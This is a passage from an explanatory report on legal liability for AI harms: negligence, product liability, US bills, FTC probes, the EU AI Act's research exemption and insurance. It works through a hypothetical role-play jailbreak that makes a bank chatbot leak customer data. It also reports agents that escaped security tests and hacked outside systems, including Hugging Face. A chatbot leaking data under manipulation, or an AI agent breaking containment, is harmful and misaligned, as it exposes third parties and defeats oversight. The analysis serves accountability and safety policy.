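| Tips and sharing between companies | Detect and attribute | Detect and sometimes attribute | Detect and attribute | Sometimes attribute, using victims' evidence |
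| Verified access | Prevents use of restricted abilities, and deters members | Prevents, unless the thief has a member's login | Prevents only at providers that require it | No effect |
| Agent identifiers | Attribute and deter | Point to the key's owner | Attribute, if every provider uses them | No effect if the user removes them |
| Filtered training data | Prevents some misuse | Prevents some misuse | Prevents some, if all the models lack the knowledge | Prevents some, until someone supplies the knowledge |
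| Fixing the target's vulnerabilities | Prevents the attack | Prevents the attack | Prevents the attack | Prevents the attack |

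## Who answers for harm: enforcement and liability

People harmed by misuse of a model can rarely recover their losses from the person responsible, who may be abroad, penniless or impossible to identify. They therefore seek compensation from the companies that built and deployed the model. Several parties can be legally liable for the same loss, and courts have only begun to decide how to divide that liability when a language model is involved.

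### A published jailbreak and a stolen identity

Suppose the bank has let its chatbot look up customers' accounts. A researcher finds a role-play prompt that makes it disclose one customer's details to another. She tells the bank, waits 90 days and publishes the prompt, but the bank does nothing. A month later a fraudster copies the prompt, obtains a customer's address and date of birth, and takes out loans in her name from another lender. The customer eventually proves that the debts aren't hers, but by then she has lost a mortgage offer and is £6,000 worse off.

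The fraudster committed the crime and owes the victim the money. But the bank gave the chatbot access to every customer's records when it could have limited each conversation to the logged-in customer's, and the developer supplied a model that the role-play can manipulate. Responsibility is divided differently when an agent causes harm nobody asked for.

| Party | If someone misuses a model | If an agent acts without instruction |
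|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Answers for the crime and the loss, if anyone can find them | There may be no attacker |
| User | Often a bystander or the victim | May answer for careless instructions, or for giving the agent access it didn't need |
| Deployer | May answer for weak access controls and ignored warnings | May answer for letting the agent run unsupervised |
| Developer | May answer for inadequate safeguards | May answer for failing to contain or monitor the agent, especially in its own tests |

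The bank can't easily blame the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded him about 800 Canadian dollars. The case closely resembles the savings bond case, but the tribunal handles small claims, its decisions don't bind other courts, and no attacker was involved.

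If the bank pays the customer, it may try to recover some of the money from the developer. Their contract will probably determine how much it can recover, and suppliers usually use such contracts to limit what they owe. The customer didn't sign the contract, so its limits don't necessarily stop her from suing the developer.

### Negligence

A company is negligent if it owes someone a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care, and so causes harm that it could have foreseen. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand put reasonable care into a formula. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss:

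$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose restricting what the chatbot can look up would cost the bank £20,000, and a leak would cost customers £2 million in total. If the chance of a leak is 0.5% a year, the expected annual loss is £10,000, and the bank can defend its decision not to spend the money. Once the prompt is public, the chance might rise to 20% and the expected loss to £400,000. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody could estimate the probabilities so precisely, but publication can make the same inaction much harder to defend.

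Publication also weakens the bank's argument that the fraudster, not the bank, caused the loss. An outsider's crime often relieves a company of responsibility, but this is less likely when the company should have guarded against that crime.

The Equifax litigation is a useful precedent from ordinary software. In March 2017 the maintainers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, published a critical vulnerability and a patch. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the credit bureau Equifax told its staff to install the patch within 48 hours but didn't check that they had. Attackers used the vulnerability to steal data on about 147 million people. In 2019 a federal judge in Georgia allowed negligence claims to proceed, and Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the FTC and other authorities. Because Equifax settled, no jury decided whether the delay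 was negligent.

Equifax could have installed a patch, but a jailbreak may have no complete fix. No court appears to have decided whether a company is negligent if it ignores a published jailbreak. The bank could argue that researchers publish too many jailbreaks for it to respond to them all. This defence partly works against the bank, because if everyone knows that models can be jailbroken, it was careless to give its chatbot every customer's records. The customer would do well to base her claim on the access controls, which the bank could have fixed without changing the model.

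She still has to prove that the fraudster got her details from the chatbot, and she may need the bank's audit trail to do so. Courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so she would probably rely on her contract with the bank and on data protection law as well.

### Product liability and consumer protection

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. This would spare the customer from proving what the developer knew, but courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of a chatbot app to go ahead. The parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed the point. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans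 to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, describes the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would classify AI systems as products throughout the United States.

The EU has already answered this question in its revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer can't reduce its liability by pointing out that a third party also contributed to the harm. But the directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a lost mortgage offer. A customer in the EU would have a better claim if a violent former partner had used the same prompt to find her address and attacked her.

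Consumer protection law forbids deceptive and unfair business practices. If the bank kept advertising its chatbot as secure after the researcher's report, the advertisement would be much easier to call deceptive. Under US federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court confirmed that the FTC can apply this standard to poor cybersecurity. In 2022 the FTC threatened legal action against companies that failed to fix a widely publicised flaw in Log4j, software used all over the internet.

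Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, and the FTC has no authority over banks. The agency could investigate the developer, but the customer would need another regulator or a different consumer law to pursue a complaint against the bank.

### A reason to fix, and a reason not to look

If liability depends only on what a company knew, a bank can be worse off for having tested its chatbot. Suppose two banks use the same chatbot. One hires red teamers, who discover the role-play and describe it in a report, but the fix is delayed. The other never tests the chatbot. When a fraudster uses the role-play, the first bank's report is strong evidence that it knew of the danger, while the second bank can say that nobody told it.

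Courts can correct this by considering what a company *should* have known. In 2013 the FTC brought a case against the phone maker HTC, partly because it had no process for handling vulnerability reports from outside researchers. US evidence rules also encourage repairs, since a plaintiff generally can't use a fix made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. The rules don't give the same protection to a red-team report written before the accident.

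Strict liability further reduces the temptation to avoid looking for flaws. A company that must pay for harm whether or not it knew about a flaw has a strong reason to find the flaw first, as the economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). By contrast, the draft law described in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) would reward companies for not testing if it requires them to mitigate only the risks they already know about.

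Outside researchers also make it harder for a company to plead ignorance. The second bank can't claim it didn't know about the problem once a researcher has sent it the prompt. But this gives companies a financial reason to keep researchers away. That is another argument for safe harbors that a company can't withdraw when it dislikes a finding.

### Agents that nobody instructed

The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks into a system on its own. University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). It is also unclear whether the blame would fall on the company that built the model or the business that used it.

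Negligence does not require intent, so the gap is larger in criminal law than in civil law. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that the FTC Act and state tort law could already support claims over agents' attacks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm also wanted Congress to let consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking law, with strict liability for deaths and serious physical injuries.

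*Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) treats the summer's break-ins as closer to foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. This seems right, and each disclosure makes the next failure easier to foresee. According to the law firm DWT (2026), the evaluator METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that later ran a similar test with the same weak containment could hardly claim that an escape was unimaginable.

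PYMNTS (2026) reported in February that judges were also applying two older laws, the federal hacking law and a California privacy law, to agents acting on a user's behalf. The agents in those disputes do roughly what the user wants, so the cases may offer little guidance on an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

### The proposals in Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Several members of Congress doubt that existing law achieves this.

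The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, deals most directly with agents that hack. Its main provisions would amend the hacking law, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. House Democrat Lori Trahan has released a draft called the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

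| Proposal | Who would be liable | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators of agents | If they knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking |
| | Developers of agents | If they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Even if they took reasonable care |
| AI LEAD Act | AI companies | If their system causes harm, under product liability law |
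| Senate duty-of-care draft | Developers | If they can't show that they took reasonable precautions |

None of these is law. Hawley announced his and Murphy's bill on 1 October, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. LaCasse says the senators planned to introduce it, but Graham (2026) says in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it.

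The draft duty-of-care bill would let the commerce secretary require developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a republished Reuters report. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the bill would override state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, it might replace victims' protections under state law with a federal duty that they couldn't enforce themselves.

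The Hawley–Murphy bill would help a company like Hugging Face more than the bank's customer, since a human fraudster attacked her and the chatbot only answered. The bill might also affect security researchers. The hacking law covers only unauthorised access, so a tester with the bank's permission should face little legal risk. But a developer that risks prosecution over an agent's hacking ability has another reason to refuse the tester's requests. Verified access could reduce that risk if courts accept it as a reasonable safeguard.

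### What regulators have done

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) first reported that the agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. In each 50-page subpoena, the FTC asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy.

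On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies, which the agency did not name, had also received such demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

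A company must respond to a subpoena, but a subpoena isn't an accusation. The FTC would next have to bring a case or negotiate a settlement. It usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its quickest way to get refunds for consumers. The most likely result may be an order to make specific changes, with fines if the company later disobeys.

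The European Commission's AI Office has judged OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach insufficient. But that breach happened during a security test, as did similar break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, so the first dispute may be about whether the AI Act applies to such tests.

### Whether the research exemption covers an escape

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on an AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this puts the tests beyond the Commission's reach. Their argument is a fair reading of the text. The companies were running security evaluations, which regulators want, and a company that risks a fine whenever a test goes wrong may run fewer tests or disclose less.

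The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment in order to gather data and check compliance. If an agent escapes a simulation and enters a real company's servers, the developer can still argue that it wasn't conducting a real-world test because it intended the test to stay inside the simulation.

The Commission has several possible answers:

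- The exemption applies only *before* release. If a model was already on sale, testing it again is hard to describe as testing prior to its release.
- Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks that stem from their development, as well as from their sale and use. This duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt.
- Exempt research must still comply with other EU law. A breach of data protection rules, for example, doesn't become lawful because it happened during a test.

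The exemption seems strongest for a test of an unreleased model that harms nobody outside the laboratory. It is weaker after an escape, because the harm reaches people who took no part in the research. However, the Act's definition of real-world testing helps the developer. The outcome may depend on which models each company was testing and whether it had released them. The EU's courts do not appear to have ruled on the question. Even if the companies win, victims can still sue under national law, because the exemption applies only to the Act.

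### Lawsuits, fines and insurance

The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only as much as the company expects to lose. Suppose a bank's chatbot causes some customers to lose £6,000 each, but only one in ten can trace the loss to the chatbot and prove it. The bank then expects to pay £600 per case, so a precaution that costs £1,000 per case looks like a waste of money. To restore the incentive, a court would have to divide the damages by the chance of success, which here means awarding £60,000. Courts don't generally do this, but better logs and attribution can increase deterrence without any change in the law by making harm easier to prove.

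Lawsuits also work poorly for catastrophes, since a company can't pay more than it has. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. The developer would then pay something for the risk of catastrophe while it still had the money. A judge or jury would have to estimate how close the accident came to disaster, and experts would surely disagree.

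Fines don't depend on a victim coming forward. But someone has to show that the company broke a particular rule, and the money normally goes to the government. A large developer probably has more to fear from a class action by thousands of customers than from fines under state frontier AI laws, which have low maximums.

Insurance helps ensure that victims are paid, and Weil would make it compulsory for some AI developers. Insurance can also make companies more careful. An insurer might offer a bank a lower premium if its chatbot can open only the logged-in customer's records, or refuse to pay if the bank ignored a published jailbreak for more than a month. That risk would encourage the bank to act, but a refusal could leave the customer unpaid if the bank had no money.

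Insurers need records of past losses to set prices, and AI companies have published few. Insurers also prefer risks that don't all cause losses at once, but one jailbreak can affect thousands of businesses using the same model on the same day. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts policy wording for US insurers, made standard clauses available for excluding generative AI from general business policies. Others see an opportunity, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover, through a company called Armilla, for losses caused by faulty chatbots. If a business such as a bank has no cover, it bears the cost of any harm it is liable for, which gives it more reason to be careful but makes it less certain that the people harmed will be paid.

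Fear of lawsuits, fines and higher insurance premiums can also discourage companies from disclosing what went wrong, which is the argument for giving them legal protection if they do. Protecting a developer who reports a near miss doesn't deprive any victim of a claim, because nobody was hurt.

Giving companies full immunity in exchange for disclosure would inform the public but leave victims to bear their losses. The bank's customer would learn exactly how the fraudster got her details but have no way to recover her £6,000. US law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on air crashes as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but families can still sue the airline and prove the facts by other means. A similar rule for AI could keep a company's incident report out of court and reduce its fine if it reported promptly, while leaving the original logs available as evidence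 and the company liable for the victim's loss.
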